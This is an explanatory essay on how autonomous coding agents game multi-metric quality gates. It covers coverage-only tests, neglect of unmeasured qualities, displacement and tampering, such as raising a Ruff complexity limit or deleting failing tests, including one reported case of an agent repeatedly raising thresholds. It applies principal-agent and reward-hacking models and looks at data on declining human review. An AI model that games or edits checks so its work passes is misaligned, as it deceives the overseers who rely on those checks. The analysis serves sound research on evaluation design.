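# How autonomous coding agents game multi-metric quality gates, and why code worsens where it is not measured

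## Quality gates, coding agents and Goodhart's law

A quality gate is a set of automatic checks, each with a pass mark, that a code change must pass before a team accepts it into the shared codebase. Sonar's *Understanding quality gates*, part of the manual for the code-analysis service SonarQube Cloud, defines each condition as a metric, a comparison and an error value. For example, a single new bug fails the condition "Reliability issues, greater than, 0". If any condition fails, the whole gate fails, and a team can have its repository refuse the change until the gate passes.

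For years, teams ran quality gates on human-written code, and a colleague usually read the change as well. Autonomous coding agents can produce changes faster than anyone can read them. These agents are language models that edit files, run commands and repeat until they reach a goal or pass a check, without a person approving each step. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Quality* that once the stakes rise, code has to be examined, and that automatic checks must do this where no person reads every change. He still reads some code himself, but in the system he recommends, people step in only when an automatic check fails, so a change that passes every check can go unread.

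A small gate will serve as the running example:

- all tests pass
- the tests cover at least 80% of the code
- no function has a cyclomatic complexity above 10
- duplicated lines make up at most 3% of the code
- the linter reports no new warnings

The 80% and the 3% are Sonar's own defaults for new code.

### What the checks compute

A test calls some part of the program and compares the result with an expected one. A single failed comparison fails the gate.

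Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics* defines line coverage as the number of lines the tests execute divided by the number of executable lines, so a module with 200 executable lines passes an 80% threshold when tests execute 160 of them. SonarQube's main coverage figure also includes conditions, the true-or-false expressions inside an `if`. A line counts as covered even if no test checks its result.

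Cyclomatic complexity is one plus the number of conditional branches in a function. Every `if`, loop or `case` adds one, and in many languages so does every "and" or "or" inside a condition. A limit of 10 therefore allows nine branches. The limit applies to each function separately, so splitting a function in two can get the code past it. A function with 14 branches scores 15 and fails, but two functions with seven branches each score 8 and pass, even though their total is 16.

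Duplication is the number of duplicated lines divided by all lines. For most languages, SonarQube counts a passage as a copy only if it repeats at least 100 tokens (words and symbols) in a row, spread over at least 10 lines. Two nine-line copies of the same calculation therefore don't raise the score.

A linter is a program that checks source code against a list of rules without running it, flagging patterns such as unused variables. A gate that requires "no new warnings" therefore catches only what those rules cover. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer's account of rebuilding an internal analytics dashboard with AI agents, lists the agent failings that are easiest to catch with a linter: functions with too many arguments, overlong files, overlong functions and high complexity. The project used ESLint, whose default preset had none of those limits switched on.

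These formulas leave out much of what people mean by good code. A web form that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database query has a security hole, but it can pass the example gate unless the linter has a rule for it. A page that takes nine seconds to load can pass too. None of the formulas include coupling, which is how many other parts of the program a class or module depends on. Readability hardly affects the results, since a function with three branches scores 4 for complexity however baffling its variable names are. Tests check what their writer thought the requirement was, so if an agent writes both the code and the tests from the same misreading, the code can pass without meeting the requirement.

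Published gates tend to have more conditions than the example but leave similar gaps. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* sets six conditions for code that agents write or modify: no new reliability issues of low severity or worse, no new security issues of low severity or worse, no new maintainability issues of medium severity or worse, no new risks from third-party libraries, at least 80% coverage, and at most 3% duplication. It has no separate complexity limit, and the library condition applies only to customers who pay for an extra product. By default, SonarQube also ignores coverage and duplication in changes with fewer than 20 new lines, so an agent that works in small pull requests (proposed changes) may never be checked against those two conditions at that stage.

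Osmani's list is wider, covering unit tests, property tests and acceptance tests, mutation testing (planting small faults to see whether the tests notice), complexity and line-length metrics, type checks, performance checks, security scans and architecture rules. He also wants gates for comprehensibility, but he gives no formula for it, and it is hard to see what one would be.

### The agent's loop and where the pressure comes from

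Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the AI company's own coding agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases that blend into each other. Suppose the example gate runs at the end of this cycle, and an agent is adding discount codes to a web shop. It reads the checkout code, writes a function and some tests, and runs the checks. The tests pass, duplication is at 2% and there are no new warnings, but coverage is 71% and the new function has a complexity of 13. The agent's second round deals only with those two failures. It adds tests, splits the function in two and runs the checks again. Coverage is now 83%, both halves have a complexity under 10, and the run ends.

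Vendors recommend this set-up. Sonar suggests connecting the agent to SonarQube so that the agent can fetch the findings and rewrite the code until it passes. For AI-written code, Sonar proposes 90% coverage, less than 1% duplication and lower complexity limits, which are mostly stricter thresholds for the same metrics. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to give Claude quantitative checks because Claude can verify those more easily by itself. This is sensible if the aim is an agent that can finish a job unattended, but it also favours whatever is easy to count.

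Optimisation pressure is anything that selects for a better gate result. The most visible source is repetition within a run, as in the discount example, which requires no change to the model. Training is another source, because developers train coding models partly on programming tasks where automatic tests decide the reward. Habits that get tests to pass therefore become more common, regardless of their other effects on the code.

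The remaining source is selection among candidates, in which a team launches several attempts at one task and keeps the one that scores best. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5% of attempts at a hard task pass with a sound change, and 15% pass with a shortcut that damages something the gate does not measure. A single attempt then has a 20% chance of passing, while the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The team gets a passing change far more often, but that change is still a shortcut three times in four, because the gate scores both kinds the same.

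Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. The best-known wording comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, among developers who write tests because they want to catch bugs, high coverage probably goes with careful testing. An agent that has to reach 80% coverage can do so without testing carefully. Goodhart's law is an adage, though, and can't be used to predict how much quality will be lost or where. That requires formal models of how effort moves between measured and unmeasured work.

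### Four things that "gaming the gate" can mean

People use "gaming" for several different events, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The definitions below are based on what happens to the code and the gate, whether or not the agent intended it.

**Gaming within a metric** improves a score without improving the quality that the score stands for.

```python
def test_invoice_total():
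    invoice_total(SAMPLE_ORDER)
```

The call executes the lines of `invoice_total`, so coverage rises, but the test never checks the amount, and the function could return the wrong total for years without failing it. Scores can also become misleading in this way when nobody is trying to raise them. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* reports that one file in the dashboard project had no unit tests of its own but had 100% statement coverage, because a broad acceptance test happened to execute it. A mutation-testing tool planted faults in that file, and the test suite missed 13 of them.

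**Neglect** means that an unmeasured dimension gets worse because no effort goes to it.

```python
for order in orders:
    order.customer = db.fetch_customer(order.customer_id)
```

This sends one database query per order. It is instant with the three orders in a typical test, but with 50,000 in production the page may stop loading. The loop adds one point of complexity and breaks no rule in the example gate. The agent had no incentive to choose the slow version or to avoid it.

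The dashboard shows neglect on a larger scale. Its three backend routes were almost identical files. When the agent added a third page that called the backend, it ignored the approach the other two shared and wrote its own. A change to how users pick a date range touched more than 40 files. The developer thought the repeated routes were forgivable because the third had only just been added, but said that agents seldom clean up a third or fourth copy unless told to. The project had linting, type checks, dependency rules, coverage and mutation testing, but it didn't measure duplication. The example gate might have failed the copied routes, but it would have passed the 40-file change because none of its five checks measures how many files a change has to touch.

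**Displacement** is an improvement in a measured dimension that comes from a change which makes an unmeasured one worse.

```python
from billing.internals import format_address
label = format_address(order.customer)
```

Suppose these lines in the shipping module replace a 15-line copy of `format_address`. The change does reduce duplication, but it makes shipping depend on billing's internals, so an edit to the invoice code can break the parcel labels. Moving the function into a shared module would have removed the copy without creating that dependency, but it would have taken a few more edits.

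This kind of displacement happened in the dashboard. Limits on file and function length led the agent to break code into smaller pieces, and the developer found much of that useful. In the web front end, however, the small components began passing more and more values down a lengthening chain, so complexity moved from inside the functions to the connections between them. The developer noticed no other trade-off of this sort. Because this is a single case from one application with no comparison version, it shows that displacement happens but gives little evidence of how often.

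**Tampering** changes the gate, its configuration or its tests instead of the code.

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint.mccabe]
max-complexity = 25
```

The limit in this settings file for the Python linter Ruff used to be 10. Deleting a failing test is another way to game a gate. Some changes to a limit are legitimate. The dashboard's developer deliberately let agents raise thresholds a little where refactoring made no sense, and wrote guidance into the linter's messages to keep such exceptions rare. That guidance turned out to be missing for complexity, the one limit that the agent raised frequently. When the developer pressed further, the agent came up with good refactorings after all.

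One edit can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, splitting a function in two may leave the logic just as tangled (gaming within the metric) and force the halves to share a dozen parameters (displacement).

Neglect and displacement are the main subject here because they are harder to detect. Comparing today's settings file with last week's can reveal tampering, and a better test or metric can expose a hollow score. But neglect and displacement can occur even when every number on the report is correct. Coverage is 83% and the duplication is gone, so rechecking the numbers finds nothing wrong.

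### Gates that average

The example gate requires every check to pass, so code containing a function with a complexity of 11 fails even with 99 percent coverage. Some gates combine the scores instead, which lets an agent offset a worse score on one metric with a better score on another.

*SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that divides software projects among several AI agents. A reviewing model scores each finished task from 0 to 100 on ten criteria: whether the code compiles, whether tests exist, whether they pass, whether the code matches the specification, and how it does on design principles, security, error handling, scalability, clarity and completeness. The task passes if the mean is at least 95 and no score is below 80.

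A mean of 95 over ten scores requires a total of 950. If security scores 80, the other nine must total 870, an average of about 96.7. At most two scores can be 80, which requires the other eight to average 98.75; with three at 80, the remaining seven would have to average more than 100. Without the floor, security could fall to 50 if every other score were 100.

Carbowitz and Kumar include the floor so that strong scores cannot offset a critically weak one in the average. They set it at 90 for their separate gate on project plans but lowered it to 80 for code. They argue that code quality involves trade-offs and that some qualities, such as the handling of security edge cases, are harder to get perfect.

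A task that fails goes back to the working agent with up to 20 lines of specific guidance. Suppose a task scores 80 for security and 940 in total. It needs ten more points to pass, and they can come from any dimension. If clearer names and fuller error handling are easier to supply than a safer login, the agent can pass the gate without raising the security score. In an averaging gate, an agent can therefore neglect a measured dimension as long as that dimension's score stays above its floor.

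An all-pass gate rules out that trade, but it also leaves slack, because further testing earns nothing once coverage reaches 80%. The SPOQ rule does at least score security, scalability and clarity, which the example gate mostly doesn't measure. A model assigns these scores by judgement, without a formula like the one for line coverage, so how flawed code can be and still get an 80 for security depends on the reviewer.

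## The theory of effort moving to unmeasured qualities

Economists modeled this problem long before coding agents existed. They asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. The answer depends on whether the parts compete for the worker's effort, and much of what theory predicts about quality gates depends on the same condition.

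### Paying for the part that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test doesn't measure. In the paper's model, the opponents can be right even though teachers respond strongly to money.

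An employer (the principal) wants several tasks done, and a worker (the agent) decides how much effort to put into each, at some private cost. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each signal. Suppose there are two tasks, and only the teaching of basic skills produces a signal. If the teacher does some of both, the best commission on basic skills is

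α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets when the worker does more of the other. The denominator lowers the commission if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the signal is noisy (σ₁²).

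How much the employer should pay for test scores depends largely on C₁₂. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes: time spent drilling makes it harder to spend time on essays, so the employer should pay less for test scores. The best commission can even be negative. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should pay more. If it is zero, the unmeasured task drops out of the formula.

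The result is stronger when all effort comes from one pool. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract here is a flat fee with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They assume people do a certain amount of work willingly. Under a flat fee, the builder doesn't care how that work is divided between speed and detail, so will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to put all the effort into finishing early.

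The comparison is imperfect because a coding agent earns no wage. Its effort is the tokens it generates, the tools it calls and the rounds it goes through before a run ends. The gate takes the place of the commission, and a line in the prompt asking for readable code takes the place of the homeowner's wishes. Risk aversion has no obvious counterpart, but Holmstrom and Milgrom say their analysis doesn't depend on it. Tasks do compete for the agent's effort, since a round spent adding tests is not spent looking at database queries. How much they compete depends on the agent's budget, and for many small changes it may be very little.

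The cited evidence comes from human firms. Electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. The model predicts this if independent sellers own the customer loyalty they build. Such sellers need strong commissions to keep working on current sales, and those commissions cost more as sales get harder to measure. Employees on a fixed wage don't need them. However, the finding concerns which contracts firms choose and doesn't directly show effort moving.

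Their advice on job design may matter more for agents. In the model, an employer with two workers should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in the other, with weak ones. A software team could copy this by having one agent work to pass the gate while another, with no score to raise, maintains the code's structure.

Another remedy would be to measure everything, but this rarely happens. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing the objectives of AI systems with legal contracts, which almost always have gaps. The same reasons largely apply to quality gates. A team may never have thought of the loop that sends one query per order. It may have considered limiting how many files a change touches and decided the rule wasn't worth writing. It may want readable code but have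 no way to compute readability. Or it may expect to add checks later, when it knows more. The paper concludes that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, so the practical task is to design well around them.

### What happens to the attributes left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model without pay or private costs. A person values L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective, called the proxy, that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A resource constraint limits the combined levels of the attributes, and increasing any attribute uses more of the resource. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

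The paper's first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose one of them were higher. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the machine could use on a mentioned attribute to raise the proxy score. The state would therefore not be final.

This is not necessarily disastrous, because the floor may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may be large. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's total utility is certain to fall below any given level. At least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor, and pushing the world too far in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, so that gains in the mentioned attributes cannot make up for ever-larger losses in the rest. The second condition tends to hold when each extra unit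 of an attribute is worth less, or takes more to produce, than the one before.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give 20. In the paper's simulation, total utility rises at first, then falls as the system keeps lowering diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement.

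The early rise matters for software because an agent's first draft is seldom as good as it could be, so an early fix may improve test results without making anything else worse. The trade-offs begin when the easy improvements run out. The model then produces displacement as well as neglect, since the machine can actively lower an unmeasured attribute to raise its score.

The theorems assume, however, that the proxy keeps rising as the attributes it includes improve, and that the machine optimizes the proxy as far as possible. Ordinary gates break both assumptions. Most give no credit for results beyond the pass marks, and the agent's run can end as soon as everything passes. The theorems therefore fit a team that keeps the highest-scoring candidate better than one that accepts any change above the pass mark.

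Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work within their model. If the machine must hold every unmentioned attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy can rise only when true utility rises. This is hard to arrange for attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently matter most. That guarantees improvement only if the machine changes things slowly relative to the updates and never sacrifices an attribute for no gain. A team that revises its gate once a year while agents merge changes every hour falls far short of the speed condition.

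### Which kind of Goodhart's law this is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a metric can diverge from a goal. In their basic set-up, which resembles a quality gate, a regulator cannot observe the goal, so it accepts any state whose metric reaches a threshold. They analyze one metric and say that several metrics behave similarly.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raises the score. Among a hundred passing changes, the one with the highest coverage probably leads partly because it contains long stretches of trivial code. In the extremal variant, selection pushes scores into a range where the metric's earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Coverage might track careful testing well between 40% and 80% but badly near 100%. *Embedded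 Agency* (2019) attributes this to optimising too hard, since typical outputs stay within the range where the relationship was observed.

The causal variant arises when an intervention changes the relationship between metric and goal, as when a teacher raises grades directly without students learning more. The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. One form is the "Cobra effect", in which a regulator rewards a metric and the agent finds a way to raise it that the regulator had overlooked. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A test that calls a function without checking the result raises coverage in the same way.

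Unmeasured qualities appear in the taxonomy as an "ignored additional cause", meaning that the goal depends on both the metric and some other factor X. If a team only selects among finished changes and X is unrelated to the metric, X acts as noise and the problem is regressional. If the agent works towards the gate because the team told it to, the problem counts as adversarial, even if the agent has no hostile aim. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about an earlier version of the taxonomy, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The objection applies to coding agents, because the category can include neglecting unmeasured qualities, writing tests that check little, and editing a settings file.

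The taxonomy also doesn't include a limit on effort. It can explain why a high score stops being informative about X, but a model needs that limit to explain why X gets worse.

### Wang and Huang's model

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the multitask model to AI agents. A piece of work has N qualities, and the person who wants it gives quality i a weight wᵢ. The work's total value is the sum of wᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the amount of quality i. The evaluation covers K of the qualities, with K smaller than N. The agent has a budget B of effort. Effort eᵢ on quality i produces qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), and each extra unit adds less than the one before.

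The agent then divides its effort as if it were maximising a sum of the qualities with these effective weights:

- for a measured quality, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unmeasured quality, (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward that the evaluation attaches to quality i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to whatever concern for the user's real aims the agent picked up in training. The gate hardly affects behaviour when λ is near 0 and almost entirely determines it when λ is near 1. The "as if" is important because the theory doesn't depend on any claim about what the agent wants. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

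Proposition 1 compares the agent's division of effort with the one that would maximise total value. The agent puts no more effort into each unmeasured quality than the value-maximising division would, and strictly less if both divisions give every quality some effort. Total value is therefore below its maximum.

The proof uses the ratio of effective weight to true weight, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one, since each rᵢ is positive. At the agent's preferred division, the last unit of effort earns the same weighted return wherever it goes. If an unmeasured quality got more effort than at the true optimum, every other quality would also have to get more to balance the returns, because the unmeasured quality's ratio is the lowest. The total would then exceed the budget, so no unmeasured quality can get more effort than at the true optimum.

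The proposition holds however the developers trained the agent, provided the effective weights describe its behaviour. The result depends mostly on this assumption, because the formula for the weights already favours the measured qualities. Wang and Huang call this part of the result an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. They add a distortion index Dᵢ, the same ratio of effective to true weight, which a team could estimate before deployment. Experts would supply the wᵢ. The rᵢ would come from the reward model's gradients or, for a black box, from changing the output slightly and observing the score. For a quality gate, the team would make the code worse in a known way and see whether any check fails.

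Teams most need the index for unmeasured qualities, but it gives all of them the same value, 1 − λ, so its ranking cannot distinguish a security hole from a poorly chosen variable name.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a change has four equally valued qualities: correctness, low duplication, speed and readability. Output on each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the budget is 12 units of effort, all weights and rewards are 1, and λ is 0.8. Total value is highest when each quality gets 3 units, which gives 4 × √3, or about 6.93.

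If the gate measures correctness and duplication, each has an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, while speed and readability have 0.2 each. With square-root output, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the relative shares are 1, 1, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 2.08. Each measured quality gets 12/2.08, or 5.77 units, and each unmeasured quality gets 0.23. Total value falls to 5.76.

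The same calculation for gates of every size gives:

| Qualities measured | Effort on each measured quality | Effort on each unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.00 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 10.71 | 0.43 | 5.24 |
| 2 | 5.77 | 0.23 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 3.95 | 0.16 | 6.36 |
| 4 | 3.00 | none | 6.93 |

Adding a speed check raises total value from 5.76 to 6.36 but cuts the effort spent on readability from 0.23 to 0.16. This is an improvement if the software's value is the sum of its qualities, but a loss if the software is only as good as its worst quality, because readability drops from 0.48 to 0.40.

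The first row, with no gate, is the model's version of the flat fee. The effective weights are proportional to the true ones, so the agent divides its effort perfectly, but only because the budget is fixed and the agent always spends all of it. A real agent with no checks may stop early, so a gate can be well worth having even if it causes neglect. Suppose the agent would spend 4 units of effort without a gate, one on each quality, and 12 with the two-quality gate. The gate would then raise total value from 4 to 5.76, even though effort on each unmeasured quality would fall from 1 unit to 0.23.

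The example also contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that a measured quality gets less effort than it should when its index Dᵢ is below 1. If the rewards for correctness and duplication are lowered to 0.9, both have an index of 0.92. Yet each gets 5.73 units of effort instead of the ideal 3, because the competing qualities have an index of only 0.2. In this example the index works as a ranking, and the value 1 has no special meaning.

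### More tools, thinner coverage

The second proposition is about agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one quality (whether the agent used it correctly), and some pairs of tools add another (whether the output of one suited the other). With T tools, the number of qualities N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact in a way that matters. N therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero.

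For instance, suppose every pair of tools interacts and the team can manage two checks per tool. With five tools, there are 15 qualities and 10 checks, so the checks cover 67% of the qualities. With ten tools, there are 55 qualities and 20 checks, and coverage falls to 36%. With twenty tools, there are 210 qualities and 40 checks, and coverage falls to 19%.

Many of these qualities describe how an agent works, and a maintainer who reads the finished code may never notice them. The counting argument probably applies better to the parts of a program than to the agent's tools. A codebase with twenty modules has 190 possible pairs of modules, and checks that cover one function or file at a time miss the connections between modules.

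Wang and Huang argue that using one end-to-end evaluator to judge everything together wouldn't solve the problem, because a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, so K is 1. This conflicts with their formula, which counts a quality as measured if improving it raises the reward. A single number that weighted all N qualities correctly would leave none of them neglected. Such a number is hard to find, and a reviewing model's average score, like SPOQ's, is at best a rough attempt.

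They also claim that distortion grows as coverage shrinks. Their proof cites Proposition 1, which shows that there is a loss whenever some qualities go unmeasured, but not that the loss rises as the covered share falls. In the square-root example, with λ and the rewards unchanged, the loss is 17% of the best possible value when the gate covers half the qualities, peaks at about 25% when it covers one in six, and drops to about 7% when it covers one in a hundred. This is because returns on the few measured qualities shrink as the agent puts more effort into them, and it divides the rest of its effort evenly. Coverage may well shrink as agents get more tools, but that doesn't mean the damage grows without limit.

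The paper ends with a conjecture, which it separates from its proofs. In the situation described so far, which the paper calls the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts effort towards it. The paper suggests that above some level of capability, agents enter a "Campbell regime" and put resources into output that is harder to evaluate. This regime is named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that indicators used for decisions attract pressures that corrupt them. In the conjectured regime, a more capable agent could leave its user worse off.

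The partial argument is that further production brings smaller returns as the budget grows, so at some point the agent gains more by making evaluation harder. The paper does not verify one condition that a full proof would need. The idea is also more plausible for some checks than for others. A reviewing model may evaluate an intricate change less accurately, but line coverage is calculated the same way however complex the code is. Editing the gate's configuration is tampering, which falls outside the Campbell regime because, under the paper's definition, the agent leaves the evaluator's code alone.

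### Where the prediction can fail

In Wang and Huang's model, an agent can neglect a quality but can't directly damage it, because each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. Work on complexity can take effort away from readability, but displacement, where that work also makes the code less readable, requires an extra link between the two. Suppose that every unit of effort on one measured quality also lowers readability by 0.1, and that the agent divides its effort as in the two-quality example. The 5.77 units of effort on the measured quality then lower readability by 0.58, which is more than the 0.48 gained from the agent's work on readability. The code ends up less readable than if the agent had left both qualities alone. Experiments in which one metric gets worse while an agent targets another could show how common such links are in real code.

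In the model, the reward keeps growing with each measured quality, but most gates only set a pass mark. Suppose the example gate requires an output of 2 for both correctness and low duplication, with no reward for exceeding it. Each takes 4 units of effort, leaving 4 of the 12. If the agent spends these according to its remaining weights, speed and readability get 2 units each and total value is 6.83, close to the maximum. At a pass mark of 2.4, only about a quarter of a unit is left for each unmeasured quality, and total value is 5.78, nearly the same as with the growing reward. Stricter thresholds on the same metrics, such as those Sonar proposes for AI-written code, move a gate toward the second case.

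All this assumes that the agent keeps working after the checks pass. If its run ends there, it uses only 8 units of effort, none of them on speed or readability, and total value is 4. A moderate pass mark therefore protects the unmeasured qualities only if something makes the agent use its remaining effort, and nothing in the agent loop described earlier does so.

A statistical argument also supports moderate pass marks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a metric that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law, which gives little reason to avoid very high scores. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal are negatively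 correlated among the top scores. Picking the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates could then be worse than picking any that pass. The result applies only loosely to coverage and duplication, because they are percentages between 0 and 100.

Work on a measured quality can also improve a related unmeasured one. For example, breaking up a 300-line function to meet a complexity limit may make it easier to read. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this kind of link can make C₁₂ negative and strengthen the case for rewarding the measured task. Wang and Huang accept this kind of benefit, but argue that some neglect of unmeasured qualities remains as long as the relationship is imperfect.

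The remaining neglect could be small. If half the effort on one measured quality also counted towards readability, and the agent divided its effort as before, readability would get the equivalent of 3.1 units, slightly more than its ideal share. In the analytics dashboard, limits on file and function length had both good and bad side effects. The qualities most at risk are probably those with little connection to anything the gate measures. Access control may be one, since shortening functions and reducing duplication do little to improve it.

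A larger budget helps less than one might expect. In the two-quality example, each unmeasured quality gets 1.9% of any budget, so the budget would have to grow from 12 units to 156 before readability got its 3 units. Total value would rise with the budget but stay 17% below the most that budget could achieve.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, find a similar result in a model where a designer rewards language models on coarse features of their output. A larger computing budget increases the amount of output but doesn't change which mixtures of qualities the designer can obtain. Giving several copies of a model different rewards and combining their outputs sometimes does change the available mixtures, which resembles the advice to separate measured and unmeasured jobs. They tested this on a toy task in which models compiled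 lists of references, which are much easier to merge than versions of a program.

Both results assume that more effort on the rewarded features keeps increasing the reward. But many code metrics have a limit, since duplication can't go below zero and coverage can't exceed 100%. Once an agent reaches those limits, it has to put further effort elsewhere or stop, just as it does after reaching a pass mark.

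An agent trained on well-structured code may have good habits and write readable functions whether or not anyone checks. In the model, that means a low λ. When λ is 0.2 instead of 0.8, each unmeasured quality gets 2.34 units and total value is 6.89, so the loss almost disappears. Extra checks then achieve little. Measuring a third quality adds 0.59 to total value when λ is 0.8 but only 0.01 when it is 0.2. Wang and Huang call better habits and wider measurement complements, but in this example they are substitutes.

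No proof can settle which value of λ is realistic, and the paper leaves controlled experiments to future work. A team could get a first impression by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the gate, then comparing the qualities that the gate does not measure. The paper also suggests giving one model more tools and checking whether its unmeasured qualities decline.

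## How much human review agent-written code still gets

A person who reads a change before it merges can catch neglect and displacement that the gate misses. Teams vary a lot in how often they merge changes on automatic checks alone, and the published figures depend partly on what researchers count as a review.

### What reviewers did besides finding bugs

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. The paper has no new data, but it gathers earlier research on what review achieves. It lists four goals of review: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, passing knowledge between colleagues, and keeping the team aware of how the codebase is changing.

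In a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that catching defects was a main motive for code review, but most review comments dealt with style, small improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues, also studying Microsoft, concluded in 2015 that reviews seldom caught deep logical errors and were mainly useful for maintainability and shared knowledge. McIntosh and colleagues did find in 2014 that review coverage was correlated with defects after release, but Monperrus points out that general team discipline could be the cause.

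A gate can take over some of this work, since a linter enforces many conventions more consistently than a tired colleague does. But a colleague who reads the discount-code change from the earlier example might ask why it ignores the promotions module that the marketing team already uses, and she would then know where the discount logic is. The gate doesn't measure either benefit, because coverage, complexity and duplication stay the same however many people understand the new function.

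Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations on demand, and that architecture belongs in design documents and dedicated design reviews. But an explanation spreads knowledge only if someone reads it, and design discussion may be moving into code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss design with them less in advance. Half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code. At a company like this, dropping human review could also remove the main occasion for discussing design.

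### One company's review queue

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, the study compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This gives a more cautious estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. The exact effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily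 to use them.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
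| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, and about half had only a silent approval. The data don't show whether those approvers read the code carefully or at all. The company kept up by letting work bypass its reviewers, including through automatic approval. Pull requests that got a human review with comments remained slow. In 2026, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from about 63 hours before the surge.

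He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments. This is some evidence against Monperrus's claim that people rubber-stamp agent code. However, comparing AI-written with human-written changes can miss a decline in review that affects both.

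Quality did not visibly collapse with less human review. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. The paper calls the merge rate essentially flat, although a footnote shows that it fell from 91% to 85%. Pull request authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work.

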